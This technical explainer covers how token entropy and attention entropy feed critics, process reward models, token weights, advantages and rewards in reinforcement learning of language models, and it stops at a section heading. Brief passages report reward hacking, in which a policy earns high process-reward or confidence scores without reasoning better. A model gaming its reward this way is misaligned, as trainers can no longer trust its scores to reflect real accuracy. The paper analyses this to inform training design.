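# Attention entropy and token entropy as inputs to auxiliary models in language-model training: what they track and how reliable they are

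## Language models, training rewards and two kinds of entropy

A large language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of text. Many then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to problems, each answer receives a numerical reward, and the training process updates the model's parameters to make highly rewarded answers more likely.

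At every token, the network also produces numbers that researchers can use to calculate how uncertain the model is. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Attention entropy measures how widely it spreads its attention over the text so far. Researchers hope that uncertainty marks where a long answer went right or wrong, so they put these measures into fixed formulas or pass them to an auxiliary model. An auxiliary model is a separate trained component that scores, weights or predicts something about the output during training and isn't needed once the main model is in use.

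### How a model produces a token

For each position the network outputs one number, a logit, per token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each by their total, which leaves positive numbers that sum to one. This is the next-token distribution. A sampler draws a token from it, appends the token to the text, and the network runs again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

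$$p(X_{1:K}) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(X_k \mid X_{<k})$$

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes the same process in reinforcement-learning terms, as a chain of decisions. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, $(x, y_{<t})$, and the action is the next token $y_t$. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model, which assigns a probability to each possible next token.

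Each layer of the network contains several attention heads, which compute attention weights. A head computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for every position it can attend to, takes the dot product of the query with each key, and passes the results through another softmax. This gives one weight per position, and the head mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights. Softmax makes the weights non-negative and makes them sum to one, so they can be treated as probabilities, as *Should We Attend More or Less?* (2023) points out, and their entropy can be computed.

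Both entropies are calculated with the same formula, but token entropy is taken over the tokens the model might write next, while attention entropy is taken over text that is already there. A broad attention distribution therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model is uncertain. Each position also has a separate attention distribution for every head in every layer, but only one next-token distribution.

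### One reward for a whole answer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses problems where a program can check the result, such as a maths problem with a known solution or code with unit tests. The reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then adjusts each sampled token's probability in proportion to its advantage $A_t$, which measures how much better the outcome was than expected. The token becomes more likely in that context if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

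Much of the research on entropy signals uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ responses (64 in the original experiments). Each response $i$ gets one reward $r_i$, and its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in response $i$ receives this same number. *DeepSeekMath* used a trained reward model to produce the rewards. RLVR replaces that model with an automatic check.

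If two of eight responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so every token in the correct responses gets an advantage of +1.73 and every token in the wrong ones gets −0.58. If six are correct, the advantages are +0.58 and −1.73. Each response with the rarer outcome therefore moves the policy more. If all eight responses earn the same reward, the advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *Range-GRPO* (2026) builds on Dr.GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the first example would be +0.75 and −0.25.

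Sharing one advantage looks crude, and it is, but the fault is noise more than error. In the plainest policy-gradient method every token also gets the same number, the reward minus a baseline, and *ARCA* (2026) restates the standard result that subtracting a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the sampled token. A useful step turns up more often in successful responses than in failed ones, so over enough samples it comes out ahead. (GRPO departs from this slightly, since each response's own reward enters the mean and the spread.)

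The number of samples needed depends on response length. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment (working out which actions caused an outcome), puts typical responses at about 500 tokens for grade-school maths and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages around 23,000 tokens on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. A single yes-or-no reward then applies to roughly 23,000 token choices. If the answer is wrong because of a sign error, the token that introduced it gets the same penalty as the commas around it and any correct algebra before it. Zhang calls this uniform advantage a crude approximation that nonetheless works on shorter responses.

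### Critics and process reward models

One established way to get a finer signal is a critic, an auxiliary model that predicts the expected reward from a partial response. The quantity it approximates is the value of the state:

$$V^{\pi}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R \mid s_t]$$

With a 0/1 reward, this value is the chance that the current policy will finish correctly from this point. If the value is 0.6 before a token and 0.2 after it, the token made a correct finish less likely, and the difference of −0.4 is a natural measure of its effect. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO is based on, trains a critic alongside the policy and computes token-level advantages from the critic's predictions.

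*DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for dropping the critic in GRPO. A critic is typically another network about the size of the policy, so it requires a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train a critic to be accurate at every token when only the last token receives a reward.

The second worry has since found support. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model, with PPO on maths problems. They then estimated true values by restarting the policy many times from the same intermediate point and counting successes. Those estimates often jumped sharply between neighbouring steps while the critic's predictions stayed nearly flat. Part of the explanation is a line of algebra. Standard training uses the final reward $R$ as the target at every position of a response, so for predictions $v_1,\dots,v_T$ with mean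 $\bar v$ the average squared error splits in two:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2$$

The second term is the variance of the predictions within the response, so the loss penalizes the critic for changing its estimate partway through. With unlimited data and a flexible enough critic, minimizing squared error would still lead to the true values. The flattening occurs in real training runs, which have neither. When Li and colleagues applied the loss at only three well-separated positions per response, the critic's error fell by 36 percent at 30 percent of the way through, 11 percent at 60 percent and 21 percent at 90 percent. *TPPO* (2026) also reports that standard PPO critics fail to track how value changes from token to token.

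A process reward model instead scores the intermediate reasoning steps. *DeepSeekMath* also tried this, normalising the step scores across the group and giving each token the sum of the scores for all steps ending at or after it. Pan and colleagues place such models between a single final reward and a reward on every token. Their weakness is that the policy changes during training and writes text unlike anything they saw in their own training, so their scores on that text are extrapolations. The policy may then learn to earn high scores without reasoning better, a failure known as reward hacking. *OPPO* (2026) notes that PRIME, one method of this family, has to keep updating its process reward model during training to avoid this.

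Neither component measures which token caused the outcome. Zhang classes both as proxies unless someone has checked them against what happens when the policy continues from that state, or when an experimenter replaces the step with another. Entropy signals from the policy itself provide extra evidence about individual tokens. *Harnessing Uncertainty* (2025) argues for using them on the grounds that PPO, GRPO and related methods all rely on an external reward for the outcome.

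### Entropy over tokens and answers

Token entropy is the Shannon entropy of the next-token distribution at one position:

$$H_t = -\sum_{a} \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and natural logarithms give the entropy in nats. If two tokens have probability 0.5 each, the entropy is $-2 \times 0.5 \ln 0.5 = 0.69$ nats. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the terms are 0.095 and 0.230, and the entropy is 0.33 nats. If one token has probability 1, the entropy is zero. Swapping the two tokens' probabilities doesn't change the entropy, so a model that puts 0.9 on the wrong digit has the same entropy as one that puts 0.9 on the right digit.

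Policy entropy is token entropy averaged over many positions and responses:

$$H(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H_t\right]$$

*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) averages entropy within each response first. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives long responses more weight. Two papers can therefore report different policy entropies for the same set of responses.

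Uncertainty about the next word and uncertainty about the result are different things. A model choosing between "so" and "therefore" may have 0.69 nats of token entropy with the answer already settled. At the opening word of a solution, token entropy may be close to zero while the answer is wide open. Answer entropy addresses the result directly. It is the entropy of the policy's distribution over final answers $a$, given the reasoning up to step $k$:

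$$H(A \mid x, y_{\le k}) = -\sum_{a} p_\theta(a \mid x, y_{\le k})\,\log p_\theta(a \mid x, y_{\le k})$$

This distribution cannot be read directly from the network, because the model has not yet generated the rest of the reasoning. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez i Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) estimates it by sampling, normally with 16 continuations from the same partial response. If 12 end in one answer and 4 in another, the estimated entropy is 0.56 nats. The entropy estimate is biased for small samples, and with 16 continuations it can never exceed $\ln 16$, or about 2.77 nats. Sampling also takes a lot of compute, so the paper estimates the entropy only at spaced checkpoints.

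Semantic entropy extends the idea to answers in free text. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers to a question, group together those that entail each other, and take the entropy over groups. In the simplest version the probability $p(c)$ of a group is its share of the samples:

$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\log p(c)$$

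Suppose four of the ten answers are "Paris" and the other six are two longer sentences that name Paris, each given three times. The entropy over exact wordings is 1.09 nats, but the semantic entropy is zero because all ten answers mean the same thing. For maths problems, the two answer-level measures are nearly equal, since converting answers such as "0.5" and "1/2" to one form already groups them by meaning.

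### Entropy over attention

For one head, at a position $t$ that can see $N_t$ positions, attention entropy applies the same formula to the attention weights $a_{t,j}$:

$$H^{\text{att}}_t = -\sum_{j=1}^{N_t} a_{t,j}\,\log a_{t,j}$$

Attention entropy is zero when all the weight falls on one position and reaches its maximum, $\log N_t$, when the weight is spread evenly over all $N_t$ positions. The maximum grows as the text gets longer, so *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), which studies attention entropy in reinforcement learning for reasoning, divides by $\log N_t$ by default. Attention split evenly between two positions then scores 1.0 if there are only two positions and 0.10 if there are a thousand. The paper also tries keeping only the $k$ largest weights, or only the first 256 positions, and rescaling the remaining weights before computing the entropy.

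A model has many attention heads, and the result depends on whether they are averaged before or after the entropy is computed. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* averages the weights over the heads of a layer and then takes the entropy. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) computes the entropy for each head and then averages. Suppose there are two heads, each with all its weight on a single position, but the positions differ. Averaging their entropies gives zero, while averaging their weights first gives 0.69 nats, which comes entirely from the difference between the heads.

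*Should We Attend More or Less?* adds a second softmax after averaging the heads, which flattens the weights further. For example, weights of 1 and 0 become 0.73 and 0.27, which raises the entropy from 0 to 0.58. Different papers may therefore use "attention entropy" for different quantities. Attention sinks also complicate all versions of the measure. These are positions, often the first token, that receive much attention whatever their content.

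### Ranking and calibration

Each of these numbers can be judged as a guide to correctness by two standards, and it can meet one while failing the other.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Suppose two correct answers have confidence scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in three of the four correct–wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Farquhar and colleagues used AUROC to test how well entropy identifies wrong answers given by frozen models of the 2023–24 generation. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, and an ordinary entropy over token sequences averaged 0.691.

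A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80 of every hundred answers it gives with 80 percent confidence should be correct. A model can rank its answers perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. If it gives four answers with confidences 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, and only the first two are right, the AUROC is 1 because both right answers rank above both wrong ones. But the average confidence is 0.975, and only half the answers are right. A confidence of 0.5 for all four would be perfectly calibrated but would not separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

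Turning an entropy of 0.33 nats into a probability of being right requires a conversion fitted on data with known answers, and that conversion may become inaccurate when the model changes. AUROC needs no conversion because it depends only on the order of the entropy values.

Picking out the most uncertain fifth of tokens requires only a good ranking, but a critic's predictions also need to be accurate in value because they are used to calculate the advantage. If the true chance of success is 0.5 and the critic predicts 0.9, a correct answer gets an advantage of 0.1 instead of 0.5. A critic that ranks whole responses well may still not assign useful credit within them. In the PPO runs of Li and colleagues, the critic got better over training at separating successful responses from failed ones, while its predictions varied less and less within each response.

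The entropies above describe the policy's own computations, without reference to the correct answer. Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues stress that there is no prior reason for them to track correctness, since a model can grow more certain of a wrong answer. The first question is therefore what token entropy and attention entropy do track. The second is whether they keep that meaning during training, as the policy changes. When Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model with GRPO, policy entropy fell from about 0.25 nats to nearly zero, mostly in the first 50 steps, a pattern known as entropy collapse. The third question is what happens when training acts on the signal, for instance by rewarding self-certainty, a confidence score that measures how far the next-token distribution is from uniform. The policy can then raise its reward by changing the measurement, even if its answers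 don't improve.

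## Where entropy enters training

During training, a developer can use measured entropy in five ways: choose data or branch points with it, feed it to a critic, scale each token's update by it, add it to the advantage, or put it in the reward. These are listed in increasing order of the maximum effect each can have on what the policy learns, so in practice a small entropy term in the advantage may have less effect than a token weight that varies steeply with entropy.

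### Low entropy caps a token's credit

All five uses lean on the idea that a token cannot have decided much if the policy was nearly certain to write it. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, turn this into an inequality. It concerns the mutual information between the token $a_t$ and the final reward $R$, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

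$$I(a_t; R \mid s_t) = H_t - H(a_t \mid s_t, R) \le H_t$$

The subtracted term is the uncertainty about the token that remains once the outcome is known. It cannot be negative, so the information cannot exceed the entropy. Suppose the policy gives two tokens probability 0.5 each. If one always leads to a correct answer and the other never does, the information equals the entropy, 0.69 nats. If both lead to a correct answer half the time, the entropy is still 0.69 nats but the information is zero. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.056 nats, so the information cannot exceed that whatever the tokens lead to. Low entropy therefore rules out much credit on average, but high entropy does not guarantee it. The reward has to supply the direction of the credit, because entropy does not.

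Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CreditFilter*, reach a similar bound by another route. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the chance of a correct finish after writing token $a$ at prefix $s$. They define the forking value of a position as the variance of $Q$ over the tokens the policy might write there:

$$\nu_t = \text{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\,Q(s_t,a) \le \tfrac{1}{2}C_t, \qquad C_t = 1-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s_t)^2 \le H_t$$

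$C_t$ is the chance that two independent draws give different tokens. The paper also proves that the expected forking values along a response add up to $V(1-V)$, where $V$ is the policy's chance of solving the problem. For a problem that the policy solves a quarter of the time, that total is 0.1875.

To see how that total was distributed across tokens, they took responses from Qwen3-8B-Base before any reinforcement learning, tried several next tokens at sampled positions, and ran each continuation to the end. Entropy located most of the consequential choices on this model. In correct responses, the most uncertain tenth of tokens held half the forking value, and the most uncertain fifth held 68 percent. The alternatives' chances of success differed by roughly the same amount across the entropy ranking, except in the top 0.25 percent (about two tokens per response), where the difference was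 about six times larger.

Both bounds, however, are averages over the tokens the policy could have written, while training has to assign credit to the one it wrote. Suppose that, at the 0.99/0.01 position, the common token always leads to success and the rare one always leads to failure. When the sampler draws the rare token, the chance of success drops from 0.99 to 0. The forking value is only 0.0099 and the entropy is 0.056 nats, so a rule that selects high-entropy tokens would skip the token that caused the failure.

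He and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B four times, each time updating only one of four classes of tokens, split by whether the response was correct and whether the token's entropy was above or below the group's average. On AIME 2024, among correct responses, the low-entropy run needed 5.5 times as many steps as the high-entropy run to reach the same accuracy. Among wrong responses, the high-entropy run converged about 1.5 times faster. These differences arise partly because the gradient on a sampled token's logit is proportional to one minus the token's probability, which averages out to $C_t$. Updates therefore barely change the logits of tokens sampled with high probability, whether or not those tokens deserve credit.

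### Choosing data and branch points

Process reward models need labels for intermediate steps, and entropy can be used to choose where a step begins. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025) do this in *More Bang for the Buck* with a method called EDU-PRM. A model generates the most likely token at each position until its token entropy exceeds a threshold of 1.0. The solution then splits into two branches, one for each of the two most likely tokens, and each branch continues in the same way to the next split. This produces a binary tree, in which each fragment is labeled using the final answers it leads to.

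Cao and colleagues built about 1.42 million training examples from 7,500 problems. Their 72-billion-parameter reward model scored 88.4 percent on the MATH part of ProcessBench, which tests how well models judge solutions, against 87.8 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. The reward model takes only text as input, and entropy affected it through the training examples. Entropy also distorted those examples, because both branches count equally even where the policy would take one of them nine times in ten, so the labels don't estimate the policy's own chance of success. In the tests, the reward model judged or selected solutions from frozen models.

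Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*, keep the two most uncertain correct solutions and the six most uncertain wrong ones out of 32. In the wrong ones, they look for the error first at the steps where uncertainty rises most, and check each candidate step by sampling new continuations. To score uncertainty, they divide each written token's probability by the sum of these probabilities over the solution, then take the entropy of the result. This score depends heavily on length and can fail to reflect the model's overall confidence at all. For example, a 100-token solution scores $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, whether every token has probability 0.99 or 0.5.

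Attention can also be used to choose branch points, and this has been tested in training. *Attention as a Compass* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes AttnRL, which splits a response into steps at blank lines. For each layer and head, it sums the attention that a step receives from steps at least four places later, and the largest sum becomes the step's score. It then samples new continuations from the two earliest steps among the top-scoring fifth. The score does not use attention entropy. When Liu and colleagues set the attention values of one step to zero in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell more if the step came from that top fifth. In training, the full method, which also filters out easy problems, averaged 57.2 percent on six maths benchmarks, against 55.0 for GRPO and 55.1 for an earlier branching method. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the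 scores were 68.7, 66.3 and 66.9, respectively.

Branching changes how often the policy trains on particular prefixes. The continuations are still newly sampled from the policy and scored by the same answer check, so training still favors correct ones.

### The gap between right and wrong

The remaining uses act on the update itself, and one short derivation separates them. Let $c_t$ be the number that multiplies $\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$, the direction that makes the sampled token more likely. In GRPO, $c_t$ is the response's advantage. Averaged over the tokens the policy might write at prefix $s$, the update is

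$$g(s) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\;\mathbb{E}[c_t\mid s,a]$$

This form shows why subtracting a baseline $b(s)$ that depends only on the prefix is harmless on average. Because $\pi\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi$ and the probabilities always sum to one, its contribution is zero:

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\,b(s) = b(s)\,\nabla\sum_a \pi(a\mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

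With a 0/1 reward the same identity settles more than baselines. Suppose $c_t=f(s,R)$, some function of the prefix and the outcome. Its average after token $a$ is $f(s,0)+[f(s,1)-f(s,0)]\,Q(s,a)$. The first term is the same for every token and drops out, which leaves

$$g(s) = \big[f(s,1)-f(s,0)\big]\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)$$

The sum is the direction that raises the chance of a correct finish from this prefix. The bracket is the gap between the number a token gets in a correct response and the number it gets in an incorrect one. As long as the gap is positive, any entropy computed from the prefix can change the size of the average update at that prefix but not its direction. A baseline changes only the noise in the update, not the gap. A weight $w(s)$ multiplies the gap. Because all prefixes share the policy's parameters, this changes how much each prefix contributes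 to the whole update, so the policy gives up progress at some prefixes for progress at others.

For example, suppose a GRPO group has eight responses and only one of the first seven is right. The eighth gets an advantage of +1.73 if it is right and −0.38 if it is wrong, a gap of 2.11. If six of the first seven are right, the eighth gets +0.38 if it is right and −1.73 if it is wrong, which is also a gap of 2.11.

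The derivation assumes a stop-gradient, so the update treats the entropy as a constant, and it covers a single update on fresh samples without PPO's clipping. It also requires that $c_t$ depend on the sampled token only through the outcome. Rewarding entropy breaks this condition by design, and using a critic can also break it unintentionally.

### Entropy as input to a critic

The network produces token $t$ from the attention row at the last position of the prefix, which depends only on the prefix. Once the sampler has drawn token $t$, the network reads it and computes a new row, using a query vector that depends on the token. Training code commonly recomputes a finished response in one pass, which puts the two rows next to each other in memory, so an off-by-one index can easily select the second row by mistake. The same mistake is possible with token entropy. The entropy of the distribution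 that produced token $t$ is safe to use, but the entropy of the following distribution isn't, because it depends on token $t$.

Suppose two tokens are equally likely, and one always succeeds while the other always fails. A critic that reads only the prefix predicts 0.5, so the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. A perfect critic that also reads the token predicts 1 or 0, so both advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing. An imperfect critic that reads the token also shrinks the advantages, and does so more as its predictions improve.

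*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn et al., 2026) measures the effect of such a leak. Its method, POISE, trains a linear probe alongside the policy to predict the chance of solving a prompt. The probe reads the policy's internal activations at the end of the prompt and of the reasoning, together with the average token entropy of the response. Since these features come from a finished response, they cannot serve as that response's own baseline. POISE therefore samples two responses per prompt and computes each one's baseline from the other. Qwen3-4B trained this way on maths problems scored 50.1 percent across seven benchmarks. With one response per prompt, it scored 40.7 percent when the baseline used that response's own features and 47.5 percent when the probe read only the prompt. Adding features from the response being judged therefore made training worse.

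A critic can bring bias back even when it reads only prefixes. PPO usually builds the advantage from differences between successive predictions $\hat V$:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \sum_{\ell\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^\ell\,\delta_{t+\ell}$$

Here $r_t$ is zero until the last token. With $\gamma=\lambda=1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and $\hat A_t = R-\hat V(s_t)$, so the critic is only a baseline and its errors add only noise. With $\lambda$ below 1, the critic bootstraps, meaning that its predictions for later prefixes replace part of the reward. At $\gamma=1$ and $\lambda=0.95$, the real reward has a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6 percent, in the advantage estimate for a token 100 places before the last, and nearly all the rest comes from predictions.

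Those later predictions depend on the token. A critic that has learned a false association between low entropy and success might predict 0.6 at confident prefixes and 0.4 at uncertain ones when the true value is 0.5 at both. If $\lambda=0$ and the critic predicted 0.5 before the token, a token that leads to a confident prefix gets an advantage of +0.1 and one that leads to an uncertain prefix gets −0.1, so the critic's error rewards confidence.

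For a fixed policy, the text determines the entropy, so giving a critic the entropy adds no information in principle, though it might save the critic some hard computation. During training, however, the policy changes while the text of a given prefix stays the same. If the policy succeeds from some prefix 30 percent of the time at step 10 and 70 percent at step 200, a text-only critic trained equally on both can do no better than predict 0.5, which adds 0.04 to its mean squared error. Entropy recomputed at each step depends on the current parameters, so a critic can use it to distinguish the two policies. This helps only if entropy and success move together in a way the critic can learn, and a critic that is retrained at every step on recent responses has less to gain.

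There is good evidence that inputs other than entropy can help a critic a great deal. In *Privy to the Foil*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) give the critic other responses to the same prompt, marked right or wrong, while the policy sees only the prompt. The critic gets one right and one wrong response when both are available. The response being evaluated is never among them, so the critic remains a valid baseline. In runs with $\gamma=\lambda=1$, their method, πPPO, raised average accuracy on five maths benchmarks from PPO's 43.5 percent to 50.3 percent with Qwen3-4B, and from 47.9 to 51.6 percent with Qwen3-8B. Late in a response, its critic's squared error was about 0.05, compared with 0.15 for PPO's critic, measured against success rates from 256 continuations per prefix.

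The ablations make it risky to extend this result to entropy. When Liang and colleagues kept the sibling responses but removed the marks showing which were correct, accuracy fell to 44.1 percent on the smaller model and 48.8 percent on the larger, close to ordinary PPO. They also prove that an extra input lowers a critic's best possible error only to the extent that it explains variation in the outcome that the prefix does not. Marked siblings show whether actual attempts succeeded, which entropy does not. Credit assignment within a response depends on step-to-step changes in value, and even with the marks, the critic's predicted changes correlated only about 0.2 with the real ones, up from near zero.

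A brief literature search in October 2026 found no published auxiliary model that trains alongside the policy and reads both token entropy and attention entropy. The closest is POISE, which trains with the policy and reads token entropy but predicts one value per prompt and does not read attention entropy. With Qwen3-4B and a six-domain training set, it averaged 58.1 percent, against 56.8 percent for DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* takes attention entropy from the policy during training but uses it in a fixed weighting rule. Uncertainty heads, small networks trained to read a model's internal signals, have so far worked on frozen models.

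### Entropy as a weight on the update

The simplest entropy weight is 1 for the most uncertain 20 percent of tokens in a batch and 0 for the rest. Zhao and colleagues replace it with a smooth curve. They rank the tokens of each response by entropy, with $q$ near 0 for the most uncertain and 1 for the least, and multiply the advantage by

$$w_c(q) = \max\!\big(2^{-q/\lambda_c},\,\varepsilon_c\big)$$

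The width $\lambda_c$ is 0.10 in correct responses and 0.14 in wrong ones. Both widths come from how fast $C_t$ falls along the ranking in Qwen3-8B-Base. The floor $\varepsilon_c$ is 0.1 in correct responses and zero in wrong ones. A token 10 percent of the way down the ranking gets a weight of 0.5 in a correct response and 0.61 in a wrong one, while the median token gets 0.1 and 0.08, respectively.

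Whether a token ranks in the most uncertain tenth depends on the entropies of later tokens as well as on the prefix, and those later entropies depend in turn on the token itself. The guarantee about direction therefore needs an extra assumption that, given the prefix and the outcome, the later entropies provide no further information about the token's effect. Zhao and colleagues checked this assumption on the base model and found a departure from it only in the top 0.25 percent of tokens in correct responses.

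Over three orderings of the training data, CreditFilter averaged 86.0 percent on the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 78.3 for DAPO, and 32.6 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 22.1. Single-run ablations suggest that the entropy ranking matters. On AIME 2024, CreditFilter scored 33.8 percent with the true ranking, 25.5 with a random one and 17.6 with the ranking reversed. Ranking tokens across the whole batch gave 26.4 percent, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to long, uncertain, mostly wrong responses keeping their weight while short correct ones lose it.

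The weight does not account for the whole gain. CreditFilter also shrinks the update from correct responses on problems the policy mostly solves. Without that rule, CreditFilter scored 79.2 percent on MATH500 with the first data ordering, below DAPO's 83.0, and 30.4 percent on AIME 2024 with the same ordering, above DAPO's 24.4. CreditFilter also produced longer responses, so it trained on 2.1 times as many tokens in the same number of steps, though it still led at equal training tokens. The curve went out of date as the policy changed. By step 300 of 400, the best-fitting width for correct responses had halved.

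Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, object to using entropy to measure how close a choice between tokens is. Suppose one token has probability 0.9 and a thousand others share the remaining 0.1 equally. The entropy is 1.02 nats, higher than the 0.69 of an even choice between two tokens, even though one token is far more likely than the rest. They instead use the difference between the two largest probabilities, which is 0.90 in the first case and zero in the even choice. Tokens with a small difference get up to four times the weight of confident tokens in a response with a positive advantage, and as little as a quarter in one with a negative advantage. The mean advantage over the response stays the same. In wrong responses, CreditFilter does the opposite and concentrates the penalty on the uncertain tokens.

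Both methods have large reported gains, which is hard to reconcile with any simple account of which tokens to blame. The gap formula resolves some of the conflict. In Liu and colleagues' worked example, a close call has a weight of 1.71 in a positive response and 0.43 in a negative one, while a confident token has 0.43 and 1.71. If right and wrong responses contain the same mix of tokens, the close call has a gap of 3.1 and the confident token 1.4 in a group where one of the other seven responses is right. Where six of the other seven are right, the two gaps swap. On average, this rule favours close calls on hard problems and confident tokens on easy ones.

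Longer responses may also explain some of the gains. The margin rule raised a 2-billion-parameter model's average over six benchmarks from 29.4 to 36.0 percent across five data seeds, but its mean answer also grew from 1,208 to 3,275 tokens. Liu and colleagues say their experiments cannot separate the score gain from the increase in length. Responses also grew longer in CreditFilter, so some of the benefit credited to better-placed rewards may come from policies reasoning for longer.

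### Entropy added to the advantage

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, add an entropy term to each token's advantage. In their code it is

$$\psi_t = \min\!\left(\alpha H_t,\ \frac{|A_t|}{\kappa}\right)$$

with a stop-gradient on $H_t$, $\kappa=2$, and $\alpha=0.4$ for GRPO. (Their printed equation also divides $\alpha H_t$ by $\kappa$.) The cap keeps the term from turning a penalty into a reward. Their account is that uncertain tokens in correct responses get a stronger push, the policy grows confident there, and the bonus fades by itself. With two 7-billion-parameter models they report gains in accuracy, and larger gains in the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts.

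That account covers only the correct responses. The same term also softens the penalty on uncertain tokens in wrong responses. Without the cap, $\alpha H_t$ depends only on the prefix, so it acts as a baseline with its sign reversed, and its average effect is zero. The term depends on the outcome only through the cap. With one of the other seven responses right and an entropy of 1 nat, the term adds 0.40 to a right response and 0.19 to a wrong one, which widens the gap between their advantages from 2.11 to 2.32. With six of the seven right, it adds 0.19 to a right response and 0.40 to a wrong one, and the gap narrows to 1.90. Below 0.47 nats, the cap never binds in these groups and the term cancels. On average, the term therefore increases learning at uncertain tokens by about 10 percent on hard problems and reduces it by about 10 percent on easy ones. If the reported gains are larger than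 this would suggest, the noise of finite batches and PPO's clipping are possible explanations.

He and colleagues avoid the cancellation by giving the term the same sign as the advantage. Above-average entropy then increases both the reward in a correct response and the penalty in an incorrect one, so the added term acts as a weight. Their settings limit the change to 10 percent of the advantage in either direction.

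### Entropy in the reward

Suppose a developer wants confident answers and replaces $R$ with $R-\beta\sum_u H_u$, again with a stop-gradient. The algorithm credits every token with the whole sum. Entropies up to and including the token's own position depend only on its prefix, so they cancel, but later entropies remain because they depend on the token. If two opening tokens both succeed half the time, but one leads to text with a total entropy of 1 nat and the other to text with 3, then at $\beta=0.1$ their expected rewards are 0.4 and 0.2. The policy learns to prefer the first, even though both are equally likely to lead to a correct answer.

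A stop-gradient cannot prevent this, as the full gradient of total entropy makes plain:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_u H_u\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\sum_{u>t}H_u\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_u \nabla H_u\Big]$$

The first part of the gradient reinforces tokens according to the entropy of the text they lead to. The second directly reshapes the distribution at each position. A stop-gradient removes the second part and leaves the first. The entropy bonus common in PPO, as Cheng and colleagues write it, adds only the second. *ACPO* (2026) sorts earlier work into methods that treat entropy as a detached signal and methods that optimize it directly. A detached entropy in the reward fits neither class well, since it changes the objective without passing a gradient through the entropy.

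Even with a small $\beta$, the entropy reward can strongly reinforce wrong answers. If all eight responses in a GRPO group are wrong, ordinary training gets no signal from them. With the entropy reward, each response's reward is $-\beta$ times its total entropy, and $\beta$ cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. The most confident wrong answer therefore gets a full-sized positive advantage. This is one way that training on confidence can make a policy more certain without making it more accurate.

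## What sets the entropy of the next token

Quite different situations can produce the same entropy, and a rule that weights tokens by entropy alone gives them the same weight. Suppose two tokens have probability 0.5 each, which gives 0.69 nats. They could be "so" and "therefore", two wordings of the same step; "factor" and "substitute", which begin different methods; or "7" and "8" in a multiplication that the model has not learned to do reliably, where at most one digit is right. Entropy also depends on the overall sharpness of the distribution, which is set by how far apart the logits are and can change without changing the ranking of the tokens.

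### Wording, choice and missing knowledge

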